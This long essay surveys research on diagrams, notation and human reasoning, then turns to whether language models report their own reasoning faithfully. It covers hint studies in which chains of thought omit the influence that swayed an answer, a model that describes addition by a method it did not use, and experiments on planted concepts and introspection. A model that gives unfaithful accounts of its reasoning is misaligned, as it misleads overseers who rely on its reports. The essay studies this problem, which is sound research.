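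In *An fMRI analysis of the efficacy of Euler diagrams in logical reasoning*, Sato, Masuda and colleagues found that people also solved syllogisms faster with Euler diagrams, and an area of their left frontal lobe was less active. The lower activity would make sense if the diagrams had replaced some of the mental work, but it can't show whether that work was understanding the sentences or reasoning from them.

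### When diagrams did not help

Other researchers found that circles made people worse at syllogisms. Sato and Mineshima cite a 2006 study by Dustin Calvillo and colleagues, whose title calls Euler circles "diagrams that hurt". The study used traditional circles, which need several drawings for a single premise. In unpublished work, Malcolm Bauer and Philip Johnson-Laird found that traditional circles helped people with difficult syllogisms but hindered them with easy ones. The most likely explanation for the conflicting results is that Sato's team had changed what overlapping circles mean, so that one drawing was enough. Confirming this would require testing both kinds of circle in the same experiment.

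In 2021, Blake and colleagues tested whether free rides help people get information about sets. People did better with Euler diagrams and line diagrams than with text when the diagrams offered a free ride. With Venn diagrams, free rides didn't always help. The researchers concluded that a broader idea, the observational advantage, better explains why diagrams are useful. A diagram has an observational advantage if a reader can see a fact in it that she would have to infer from the text, whether or not the diagram began as a translation of that text. A reader may still overlook a visible fact, so an observational advantage can't predict how much a diagram will help a particular person.

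Statements with "or" should be especially difficult to draw, because they leave open which possibility is true. Bauer and Johnson-Laird (1993), in *How Diagrams can Improve Reasoning*, tested diagrams on problems like this one, in which both parts of a statement could be true together:

- Raphael is in Tacoma, or Julia is in Atlanta.
- Julia is in Atlanta, or Paul is in Philadelphia.

Five combinations fit these statements. Julia is in Atlanta in four of them. In the fifth she is not, but Raphael is in Tacoma and Paul is in Philadelphia. So either Julia is in Atlanta or both men are in the cities named. According to Johnson-Laird, people reason by imagining the possible situations, called mental models, and make mistakes because they can't keep track of several at once. If so, a diagram that shows the alternatives should help.

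Bauer and Johnson-Laird's first diagrams put each person's name in an oval that stood for a city and used a box to mean "or both". People drew correct conclusions for 28% of the problems with these diagrams and 32% of the problems with sentences. Bauer and Johnson-Laird realised that the box was as arbitrary as the word "or", and that nothing in the drawing showed that someone was away from a city.

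The second experiment used a diagram of a path with gaps in it. Each person in the problem was a shape that fitted only the gap for his or her city, and participants had to work out which shapes would complete the path. Leaving Raphael's shape out of its gap meant that he was not in Tacoma. When a statement ruled out two people both being in their cities, each one's shape had an attachment that blocked the other's gap. The diagrams were printed, so participants could only imagine moving the shapes.

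This time, the diagrams helped. Forty-eight Princeton students with no training in logic each solved four problems, half of the students using diagrams and half using sentences. The diagram groups reached the correct conclusion 74% of the time and took 99 seconds on average, compared with 46% and 135 seconds for the sentence groups. The advantage was the same whether the problems were about people and cities or about switches and lights.

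The second experiment compared these diagrams with sentences directly, so it is good evidence that the diagrams helped, but weaker evidence about why. The new diagrams showed the alternatives and also turned the problem into a puzzle with a path to complete, and either change might have made people more accurate. The sentence groups also did better than in the first experiment (46% against 32%), so the two experiments' results are not strictly comparable. A test of the theory would keep the puzzle and vary only whether people could see the alternatives.

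Diagrams also help some people more than others. *Contrasting the cognitive effects of graphical and sentential logic teaching* (Stenning, Cox and Oberlander, 1995) compared an ordinary logic course with one that used Hyperproof, a program that combines diagrams with sentences. Stenning's later review, *The cognitive consequences of modality assignment for educational communication*, reports that how much students benefited from each course depended substantially on their abilities. A class can therefore improve on average even if some of its students would have learned more from sentences.

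### Whether people need diagrams to reason

People without diagrams still got almost half the syllogisms right, and almost half of the second set of problems about "or", so people don't need a drawn diagram for every short deduction. Some of them may have imagined one, as people who reason spatially say they do. But an imagined diagram can't fully replace a drawn one. Bechtel, in *Diagrammatic Reasoning*, reports research showing that the two make different reasoning possible. One practical difference is that a circle on paper stays in place while the reasoner thinks about something else, whereas she has to keep an imagined circle in mind.

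This difference should matter more as problems get longer. Ericsson and Simon estimate that people can attend to about four familiar items at once. Raphael's problem has five possible situations and the pulley problem has 25 facts, so most people would need to keep some of the information somewhere else. A diagram on paper can hold it, but so can a written list of sentences, and a chess expert can remember a whole position by recognising familiar patterns in it.

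Bauer and Johnson-Laird varied how many possibilities people had to consider. In their second experiment, the diagram and sentence groups combined got 76% of the problems right when the "or" statements ruled out "both", but only 45% when they allowed it, which leaves more possibilities open. The sentence groups got few of the harder problems right. But two levels of difficulty can't show at what point people start to need help, or whether written notes would help as much as a diagram. A direct test would give people increasingly long deductions and let some draw, some write only sentences, and the rest do neither. If the last group began to fail at a length that both other groups could manage, people would need to put something on paper at that point, but not necessarily a diagram.

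## How written notation carries reasoning and makes it checkable

Multiplying 347 by 957 in one's head is hard mainly because there is so much to remember. As Adams and Aizawa (2001) point out in *The bounds of cognition*, a person has to keep track of the digit she is carrying, the column each digit belongs to and how far she has got. On paper, she writes the carried digit above the next column, lines up the numbers to show which digits go together, and looks at her last line to find her place. Her three partial products are 2,429, 17,350 and 312,300, which add up to 332,079.

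If she suspects a mistake, she can go back and check the 17,350. Someone working in her head may have forgotten that number and have to start again. Other people can check the page too, and it can show details that speech leaves unclear. A person who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud might say the same words whichever number she splits up, but on paper the layout usually shows which one she split.

Notation also lets people apply a rule to the shape of the symbols without thinking about what they mean. *Why scaffolding is the wrong metaphor* contrasts this with ordinary language. Anyone who knows English can split "Mary and John are in the kitchen" into "Mary is in the kitchen" and "John is in the kitchen", but this hardly helps her work anything out. In algebra, much of the work is replacing one expression with an equivalent one. A student who recognises the form of x² − 9 = 0 can rewrite it as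 (x − 3)(x + 3) = 0 and see that x is 3 or −3 without knowing what x stands for.

### Looking for gaps in a proof

The German mathematician Gottlob Frege wanted to find out how much of arithmetic follows from logic alone. This meant writing proofs without gaps, because a reader who fills in a missing step may rely on an intuition without noticing. Frege found ordinary language too imprecise for complicated proofs, so in *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script", 1879) he introduced a notation for whole proofs, designed to expose "every presupposition that tries to sneak in unnoticed".

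He also limited himself to one rule of inference. If a proof already contains "if A, then B" and "A", the next line may be "B". This makes a missing premise easy to find, as in the following argument:

- All living things need water.
- Roses need water.
- Therefore, roses are living things.

Let L mean "it is a living thing", W "it needs water" and R "it is a rose". In modern notation, with an arrow for "if … then", an attempt to prove the conclusion for any one thing looks like this:

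| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → W | First premise |
| 2 | R → W | Second premise |
| 3 | R | Suppose that the thing is a rose |
| 4 | W | Lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | L | None |

To write L, the reasoner needs an arrow to L from something she already has. Line 1 has the right letters, but it says L → W. She could finish the proof by adding W → L, which means that everything that needs water is alive. Once she writes this down, she can see that it is false, because steam engines need water. The gap is easy to miss in prose because the conclusion happens to be true.

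Someone who didn't know what the letters meant could also find this gap, but wouldn't know how to fill it correctly. Adding R → L would also complete the proof, but that assumes the conclusion. The notation also can't show whether anyone had W → L in mind. A person who accepts the argument in prose may have believed that premise, or may have just known that roses are alive, without reasoning.

Translating an argument into symbols can introduce mistakes. If the reasoner misreads the first sentence and writes it as W → L, every later step will be correct, and a checker who looks only at the symbols won't notice the error. Frege didn't expect his notation to replace ordinary language. He compared language to the eye, which is useful for almost everything, and his notation to a microscope, which shows much finer detail but is useless for most other purposes.

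### Arguments about roses and wampets

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes points out in *Notations in logic* that Frege made testable claims about psychology. He thought that people let unstated beliefs into their reasoning, and that a suitable notation could help prevent this. Good evidence supports the first claim, since people often accept invalid arguments when they believe the conclusion.

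Dutilh Novaes supports the second claim partly with a 1999 study by Sá, West and Stanovich. Only 32% of participants recognised that the argument about roses was invalid. The researchers then described an imaginary planet and gave the same people another argument of the same form: all animals of the hudon class are ferocious and wampets are ferocious, so wampets are animals of the hudon class. This time, 78% recognised that the argument was invalid.

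Nobody has prior beliefs about wampets, and Dutilh Novaes suggests that letters and other symbols may help for the same reason. She thinks the rules of a notation also help, because they specify exactly which steps are allowed. But the participants in this study read sentences, not symbols, and Dutilh Novaes acknowledges that researchers have done little to test whether notation itself reduces bias.

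The improvement from 32% to 78% may not show better reasoning either. "Invalid" was the right answer both times, so people could have scored well on the second argument just by being reluctant to accept anything about wampets. A better test would also include valid arguments and compare familiar words, invented words and letters.

According to Dutilh Novaes, Frege thought that the intuitive steps mathematicians take are usually correct, but he wanted to know what those steps depended on. A notation can help with that even if it never corrects an error.

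### How spacing changes what people read

A rule such as "multiply before you add" depends only on which symbols are on the page and in what order. Landy and Goldstone (2007), in *How Abstract Is Symbolic Thought?*, tested whether the spaces between the symbols also affect people's reasoning. They asked students whether the two sides of equations like this one must be equal:

a+b  ×  c+d  =  c+d  ×  a+b

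The two sides of a+b × c+d = c+d × a+b need not be equal. If the letters stand for 1, 2, 3 and 4, multiplying first makes the left side 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 and the right side 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. But the spacing makes a+b and c+d look like units. Someone who adds first will get 3 × 7 on the left and 7 × 3 on the right, and wrongly conclude that the two sides are always equal.

Each student judged 240 equations. Some had narrow spaces around the multiplication signs, some around the plus signs, and the rest were evenly spaced. For half of the equations, the answer was the same whether the student multiplied or added first. Landy and Goldstone reminded the students of the order of operations at the start, set no time limit, and showed them after every answer whether it was right.

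| Narrow spaces | Correct when the order of operations mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Around multiplication signs | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Around plus signs | About 55% | About 93% |

Misleading spacing lowered the students' accuracy by 38.7 percentage points when the order of operations mattered and by only 2 points when it didn't. If the unusual layout had simply confused them, they should have done worse on both kinds of equation. On the equations where order mattered, 43 of the 44 students in the analysis did better when the spacing agreed with the order of operations. Landy and Goldstone left out seven others who had scored below 60% on evenly spaced equations, but including them did not remove the effect.

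The students remembered the rule, since someone who always added first would have got almost all of the equations in the lower left of the table wrong. They seem to have followed the rule some of the time and the spacing at other times. The feedback helped, but misleading spacing still lowered accuracy by 14 points at the end of the experiment.

When the researchers questioned the students afterwards, some realised that the grouping had influenced them, while others believed they had followed the standard order of operations. Landy and Goldstone don't say how many gave each answer, so this is only limited evidence about introspection. It does show that a person can look at every symbol on a page and know the rule for reading them without knowing how the layout guided her. *Gestalt Reasoning with Conjunctions and Disjunctions* suggests that people may have no conscious access to some of the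 groupings they use in reasoning, and so can't justify the judgments that depend on them. People can sometimes detect the influence of grouping, as some of these students did, although the feedback may have helped them.

Landy and Goldstone also tried subtler ways of grouping symbols. In one experiment, they put letters that are neighbours in the alphabet on either side of a multiplication or plus sign. Of 65 students, 36 did better on the equations where order mattered when the neighbours were multiplied, 14 when they were added, and 15 did equally well either way. The effect was small, but few people would guess it exists, so it would suit the kind of introspection test Morris proposes.

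Psychologists disagree about why layout matters. On the traditional view, people translate an equation into mental symbols and then apply rules to them. *A perceptual account of symbolic reasoning* questions this view because the translation should discard the spacing. Landy and Goldstone think people often reason with the groups they see, and examine individual symbols only when they need to. *Bringing Back the Balance* argues that general habits of perception and limits on attention could explain the effect of layout, since people tend to see objects that are close together as a group.

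Learning algebra may change how people see equations. *Mastering algebra retrains the visual system to perceive hierarchical structure in equations* reports an experiment in which letters in an expression changed colour. The 78 people who knew that multiplication comes before addition were slightly better at judging the colours of two letters if a multiplication sign separated them, while the 46 who didn't know the rule were slightly better if a plus sign did. This fits the idea that people who know algebra see a product such as b × c as a single object, but the comparison can't rule out that people who already see equations this way find the rule easier to learn.

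Seeing closely spaced symbols as a group usually helps, because people tend to leave less space around multiplication signs when they write. If the spacing misleads someone, she can put brackets around each product and check her answer again, and she may find her mistake without learning what caused it.

### Whether symbols on paper are part of thinking

If layout can change how someone reasons, writing on paper might be part of thinking. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue for something like this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In long multiplication, they say, the brain performs some operations and people carry out others by manipulating symbols on paper. They believe that a process we would call thinking if it happened in the head should also count as thinking when it happens outside. Remembering to carry the 4 after multiplying 7 by 7 is thinking, so on this view writing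 the 4 above the next column and reading it later is thinking too.

Adams and Aizawa accept that thinking could in principle extend beyond the skull, but deny that anything on the paper is in fact thinking. They compare pencil and paper to lopping shears, which help a person cut thick branches without becoming part of her muscles. A written 4 means four only because people have agreed that it does, but Adams and Aizawa think thoughts have meaning without such agreement. They also argue that brains process information in ways that tools do not.

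In a later article, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of assuming that whatever interacts closely with a thinker is part of her thinking. They point out that a nerve makes a muscle contract but is not part of the muscle, which shows that close interaction isn't enough. They also joke that, according to Clark, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is connected to a mathematician. The joke is less effective, because a single neuron doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and neurons are part of thinking.

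Clark offers imagined Euler circles as a counterexample to the argument about meaning. Overlapping circles stand for overlapping groups only by convention, yet picturing them can be part of reasoning. Adams and Aizawa reply that the convention explains how people came to have such mental images, but not what gives the images their meaning. Similarly, people couldn't picture cars until someone invented them, but nobody had to agree on what a mental picture of a car would mean.

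Adams and Aizawa also say that a cognitive process need only involve some meaning that doesn't come from convention. This weakens their case for excluding the paper from the process, because a person working on paper has thoughts in her head as well as numerals on the page, so the whole activity meets the condition. They have to rely mainly on their other argument, that paper works too differently from the brain.

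Richard Menary accepts that paper and brains work differently, and thinks this is why writing matters. In *Mathematical Cognition*, he argues that people inherit established ways of using symbols, and learning them transforms what people can think. He believes Clark gives the brain too much credit and these shared practices too little. In *Writing as thinking*, he makes a similar case for written sentences. *The incredible shrinking system* adds that people have to learn to write out proofs because they can't manage long sequences of complex symbols in their heads. Adams and Aizawa could accept this too, since a telescope lets people see things they otherwise couldn't without being part of the eye.

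Experiments may be unable to settle this dispute, because both sides expect people to calculate better on paper. But the answer affects what someone learns by rereading her own work. If Menary is right, she is looking at part of her reasoning, though she isn't introspecting, because anyone else can read the same page. If Adams and Aizawa are right, she is looking at a record from which she can infer what she thought. Either way, she can't tell from the page how she grouped the symbols as she read them.

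### Proof and discovery

If every step in a written derivation obeys the rules, the derivation shows that the conclusion follows from the premises. It doesn't show whether the premises are true, how the writer found the conclusion or why she believes it. Frege made a similar distinction in the first paragraph of his preface. He wrote that people can arrive at the same statement in different ways, but that the best way to prove it depends on the statement itself.

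A reader can check a written proof completely without knowing how the writer found the result. For example, the sums 1, 1 + 3, 1 + 3 + 5 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 come to 1, 4, 9 and 16. One person might notice that these are all square numbers and guess that the first n odd numbers always add up to n². Another might draw a square of dots, add a row and a column to make the next square, and see that each addition takes the next odd number of dots. Both could then write the same proof. The formula is true for n = 1. If it is true for some n, adding the next odd number gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it is also true for n + 1.

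In the third century BC, Archimedes published a strict geometric proof that a sphere takes up two-thirds of the volume of the cylinder that just encloses it. In a letter to the scholar Eratosthenes, he explained that he had first found such results by imagining thin slices of the solids balancing on a lever, a method he did not accept as proof. The letter was lost for centuries until Johan Heiberg identified a copy in 1906 beneath the text of a medieval prayer book. Before then, mathematicians could check the proof but could only guess how Archimedes had found the result.

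Archimedes' letter is a retrospective report. It is more believable than most because the balancing argument is detailed and leads to the right volume. But this doesn't prove that he found the volume this way, since he could have worked out the argument later. A mathematician who sees an answer suddenly may not be able to give even this kind of account, if insight is as hard to report in mathematics as it seems to be for people solving puzzles.

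Rough notes are better evidence of how someone discovered a result than a finished proof is, especially if the notes include failed attempts and dates. The proof may leave out the examples that suggested the result and the approaches that didn't work, because readers don't need them to check the argument.

A person may also write a correct proof of something she believes for another reason, such as having tried it on hundreds of numbers or heard it from a teacher. One way to test whether her belief depends on the proof is to show her an apparent mistake in it. If she remains just as sure of the conclusion, her confidence probably didn't depend on the proof. Asking her in advance how she would react would be less informative, because she would have to predict her own behaviour, perhaps from a theory about how mathematicians ought to behave.

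## How accurately language models report their own reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by calculating which token is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, including many descriptions of how people think. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

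When a user asks a language model to choose between two homes, the model may write out intermediate steps, which researchers call its chain of thought, before it answers. If it picks the larger home, the user can ask why, and it will write an explanation. The user can also ask about something inside the model, such as how much weight it gives to size. Any of these reports could be plausible but false, because a model trained on thousands of people's reasons for choosing a home can produce similar reasons whatever led to its own choice.

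Researchers can check a language model's reports about its own reasoning more directly than psychologists can check people's, because researchers can record and alter the numbers inside a model while it works.

### What a chain of thought leaves out

Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran an experiment similar to Maier's with the swinging cord. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches the process that produced the answer, and by this test the chains of thought had low faithfulness.

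The models may still have used what they wrote. A model calculates each token from all the text so far, including its own chain of thought, so each written step can affect what follows. If a model has written that 347 × 7 is 2,429, it can use that number in a later addition, much as a person does on paper. But choosing each token also involves many calculations that don't appear in the text. In the hint experiment, a model might have compared the answers at length and described the professor's choice more favourably because of the remark. The comparison would then have led to the answer, and deleting it might have changed the answer, but a reader couldn't tell why the comparison favoured the professor's choice.

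Researchers can alter a written step in a chain of thought to test whether the answer depends on it, or plant a hint in the prompt to test whether the chain of thought leaves out an important influence. A chain of thought can pass the first test and fail the second. It may also be more complete for a long calculation, which a model can't finish without writing down intermediate results, than for a multiple-choice question it could answer immediately.

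Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that studies of this kind test what models mention unprompted, and that a model might be able to report more if asked. The studies also don't show where an accurate chain of thought comes from. A model that mentions the professor may only be applying general knowledge that professors' opinions are persuasive.

### The method taught in school

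Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they describe two calculations that run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

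The explanation describes a correct way to get 95, but the model didn't use it. The model probably learned to add and to explain addition separately, since its training text contained many sums and many descriptions of carrying the 1, but no descriptions of its own two routes. A person who adds with an odd shortcut might also explain the sum by the school method, but she could probably describe the shortcut if pressed.

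When a language model explains an answer, it could in principle draw on the calculations that produced the answer as well as on the text, because those calculations remain available while it writes later words. The experiments on internal states test whether models do this.

### Preferences that researchers instilled

Plunkett and colleagues adapted the study of people choosing homes and films to two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters who each made one type of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos. They gave each character five random attribute weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each character, showing which option the character preferred but never the weights.

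When the models made new choices for the characters, the weights fitted to those choices correlated .84 and .87 with the weights the researchers had meant to instil. In separate conversations, where the models could not see any choices they had made, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation of reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
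|---|---|---|
| Original models guessing the instilled weights | .10 | −.01 |
| After fine-tuning on choices | .54 | .50 |
| After further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| New characters, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| New characters, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

For the third row, the researchers trained the models to report the weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. The last two rows concern 100 characters whose choices the models had never seen. The models chose for them based on the preferences they already associated with such a person.

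A model could reach these correlations by knowing only roughly what each character liked. If the weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, reports of +1 for everything the character wants and −1 for everything he doesn't will correlate .87 with them. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the people choosing homes, who averaged about .80. But that figure is an average of separate correlations for each person, while the models' figures pool 500 attributes.

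Plunkett and colleagues also acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught the models to describe the preferences as well as act on them. A model trained on Macbeth's choices might associate him with low ceilings and repeat this when asked, without examining how it chooses. Training can have such side effects. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words. The model then got better at answering questions such as "What will my first word likely be?", although it hadn't been trained on any such questions.

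Fine-tuning on choices can't explain the results for the new characters, because the models had no such training for them. General knowledge might explain them, since most models could guess what Jean Valjean, one of the new characters, would look for in a breakfast cereal. Nobody tested whether a different model could predict GPT-4o's weights equally well.

According to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), Morris and Plunkett raised the more general concern that a model can describe one of its internal states accurately even though the description doesn't depend on that state. One could test this by altering a preference inside the model without retraining it and seeing whether its report of that preference changes to match.

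### Whether a model predicts itself better than others do

Felix Binder and colleagues gave models a version of the observer test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They asked each model to predict details of its own answers, such as the second character of its answer to a certain prompt. After fine-tuning on this task, each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model did after training on the same facts about that behaviour.

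A model could do this without knowing how it produces its answers. It might work out the answer internally and pick out the second character, just as someone can predict which of two films she would choose by choosing one. *Looking Inward* gives this kind of self-simulation as a possible explanation, and it fits the models' failures. They could not predict some properties of long answers, which a model can't work out in full before it starts writing. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway them, the kind of influence that Chen's models usually failed to mention.

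Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise another objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model may predict itself better than it predicts another model simply because the two differ in training and design. To control for this, they tested 21 models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers they started from before training.

They first measured how much each model favoured one of two sentences, using the probabilities it gave them:

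D = ln P(sentence 1) − ln P(sentence 2)

For example, if a model is four times as likely to write "the keys are here" as "the keys is here", D is ln 4, or 1.39. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured each answer. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own D more closely than they match its twin's D.

Song and colleagues found no sign of this across 294 pairs of sentences on which the models didn't all agree. Most models judged grammar quite accurately by either method, but the two methods often gave different answers for particular pairs. The researchers also found no privileged access in a second experiment, in which they asked models which word should come next. Comparing twins is a strict control, but it makes private knowledge hard to detect. If twins assign almost the same probabilities, even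 a perfect report by one will describe the other nearly as well.

Naphade and colleagues obtained a more favourable result with Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks that models had to do without a chain of thought:

- predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, in their own answer;
- predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length;
- identify which of five versions of a question had produced one of their answers;
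- write clues from which another copy of the same model could guess a secret word.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and the difference was statistically significant (p = .021). But the comparison didn't control for how similar the models were, so the objection from the grammar study still applies. The researchers also learned little from the clue task, because every model scored above 90%.

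The dilemmas produced the most interesting result. For each one, the researchers compared a model's choices after a chain of thought with its immediate answers and with its predictions of what it would choose. They measured the difference between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two options A and B is

p_A ln(p_A/q_A) + p_B ln(p_B/q_B)

Here p is the probability of each choice after reasoning, and q is its probability in the immediate answers or the predictions. Suppose a model chooses A 80% of the time after reasoning. If it chooses A 50% of the time when it answers immediately, the divergence is 0.19. If it predicts A 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.03. GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers were.

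This may only mean that asking a model what it would eventually decide makes it analyze the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues examined the internals of a different model, Qwen3-32B, and found that the request for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text. In their example, this accounted for 23.9% of the shift in its answer. They suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, which could improve the prediction without any knowledge of the model's own habits.

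### Concepts planted in a model

In another kind of experiment, researchers insert a concept into a model and ask whether the model can report it. As a model processes text, it passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of layers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Claude models just before they answered "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that stood for bread. Adding this pattern to a model's activations during another conversation makes the model more likely to mention bread.

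Lindsey told the models that he might plant a thought in this way and asked whether they detected one. A model succeeded only if it answered yes before mentioning the concept and then named it correctly. The order mattered because planting "bread" might make a model write the word, and the model might then answer yes only because it noticed the odd word in its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. It reported no planted thoughts in 100 trials without one, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 4%.

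The 20% comes from the layer and strength that worked best. Some failures were odd. When Lindsey planted "ocean", the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that he might plant something, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the models he tested. The more capable models Anthropic has since released might do better, although among the other models he tested, more capable ones weren't consistently better.

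Planting a concept didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so it hadn't just become more agreeable. Lindsey also tried to rule out that the model claimed to detect a thought so it could write about it. He told it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in place of a model's reply to a sentence, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. It normally said the word was an accident. If he had planted the idea of bread in its activations before the reply, it more often claimed that the word was intentional and gave a reason for it. Planting the idea after the reply had no such effect. The model's claim about its intention therefore depended on its earlier activations, as a real memory of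 an intention would, but the reason it gave was made up.

### Detecting that something is wrong

Lindsey thinks his results could be explained by the model noticing that its activations are unusual without detecting what was planted. Once the model has answered yes, the planted pattern itself will push it towards the right word.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested this explanation in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large models that anyone can download.

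| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Detected a planted thought, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named it correctly, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms with nothing planted | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words. If the models had partly detected the concept, those guesses should have been related to it. Writing the planted word earlier in the conversation also helped the models name the concept more than it helped them notice that something had been planted. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped adding the pattern before Qwen began its answer, it named the concept much less often. They compare this to the explanations people invent in Nisbett and Wilson's account.

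Some of the apparent detection may not be real either. When a concept was planted at one setting, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3% of its coherent answers, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report a planted thought in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald still found more detection than these biases could explain, but only at some layers.

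The models may also detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald translated the activations in the middle layers into words. Planting a concept often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in those layers, even in trials where later layers suppressed the "yes" and the model answered no.

Noticing an anomaly is a real but limited form of access, because someone who reads only the conversation can't do it. But it would rarely help a model explain an ordinary decision. A model swayed by a professor's opinion, for example, may have normal activations. The components that detect anomalies may have other uses, though. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report signals that arise naturally in their own activations, and found that the components responsible for detecting anomalies also helped to report these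 signals.

### What should count as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition. A model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. When they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't do. They think Gemini was imitating what people write about their poems, so its description doesn't meet the definition.

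"Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?" accepts some of a model's reports about its temperature as introspection. Temperature is a setting that controls how random the model's writing is. The model gives each possible next word a score z and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If only two words are possible and they score 2 and 1, the model picks the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 66% of the time at 1.5. Gemini had no direct access to its temperature, but it sometimes reported correctly whether it was high or low after writing a sentence and considering how strange the sentence was. The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the report, so the report was causally connected to the temperature.

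Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. In their example, a person who looks at a thermometer and concludes that she has a fever is not introspecting, because anyone else could read the thermometer too.

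They also tested whether models could report their own temperature accurately. Four models from OpenAI and Google nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a crazy sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. Overall, their reports were no more accurate than guessing, and no better than other models' judgments of the same sentences. Temperature reports are therefore a poor example of introspection even under the undemanding definition, which requires accuracy. Comșa and Shanahan had offered the example as an illustration and left how often models are right to later research.

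Comșa and Shanahan can reply that some theories of human introspection, such as Carruthers's, don't involve a special route to one's own thoughts either. Even on his theory, though, people have private evidence, such as inner speech. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a chain of thought hidden from the user could play a similar role. But an outsider allowed to read it could draw the same conclusions.

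The stricter definition picks out the reports that would be most useful. If another model can judge the temperature equally well from the text, nobody needs to ask the first model. But the definition also makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do, whereas people wouldn't stop introspecting if brain scanners improved. If someone invented an easy and reliable way to read planted concepts from activations, a model that detected them would no longer be introspecting, even though nothing inside it had changed.

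Lindsey prefers a version of the stricter view, in which a report must depend on the state it describes and must not rely on text the model has already written. He also wants evidence that the model represents the state as its own. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin with "I am thinking about" and add "love" only because of the push. Asking whether it detects an unexpected thought is a better test, because the researchers didn't push it towards the word "yes". Lindsey regards a "yes" as indirect evidence and says he didn't demonstrate that the model represents the state as its own.

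*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a model uses the same internal structure to make a decision and to report on it. For addition, this check would probably show that it doesn't. The result would be harder to interpret for instilled preferences. If a model used the same stored association between Macbeth and low ceilings to choose for him and to describe him, the choice and the report would share a structure, but the model might still have no access to how it combined his five preferences.

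### Which internal states can reach a report

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that models can put only a privileged part of their internal information into words. They drew on a theory that most brain processing is automatic, but a small amount of information becomes widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe her plan to go shopping but not how her brain adjusts her posture.

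MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains how researchers identified the concepts that a model was ready to express at a given moment. They measured how the model's activations affected what it eventually wrote, averaged over many contexts. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache describe these concepts as lying within a band of intermediate layers in their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

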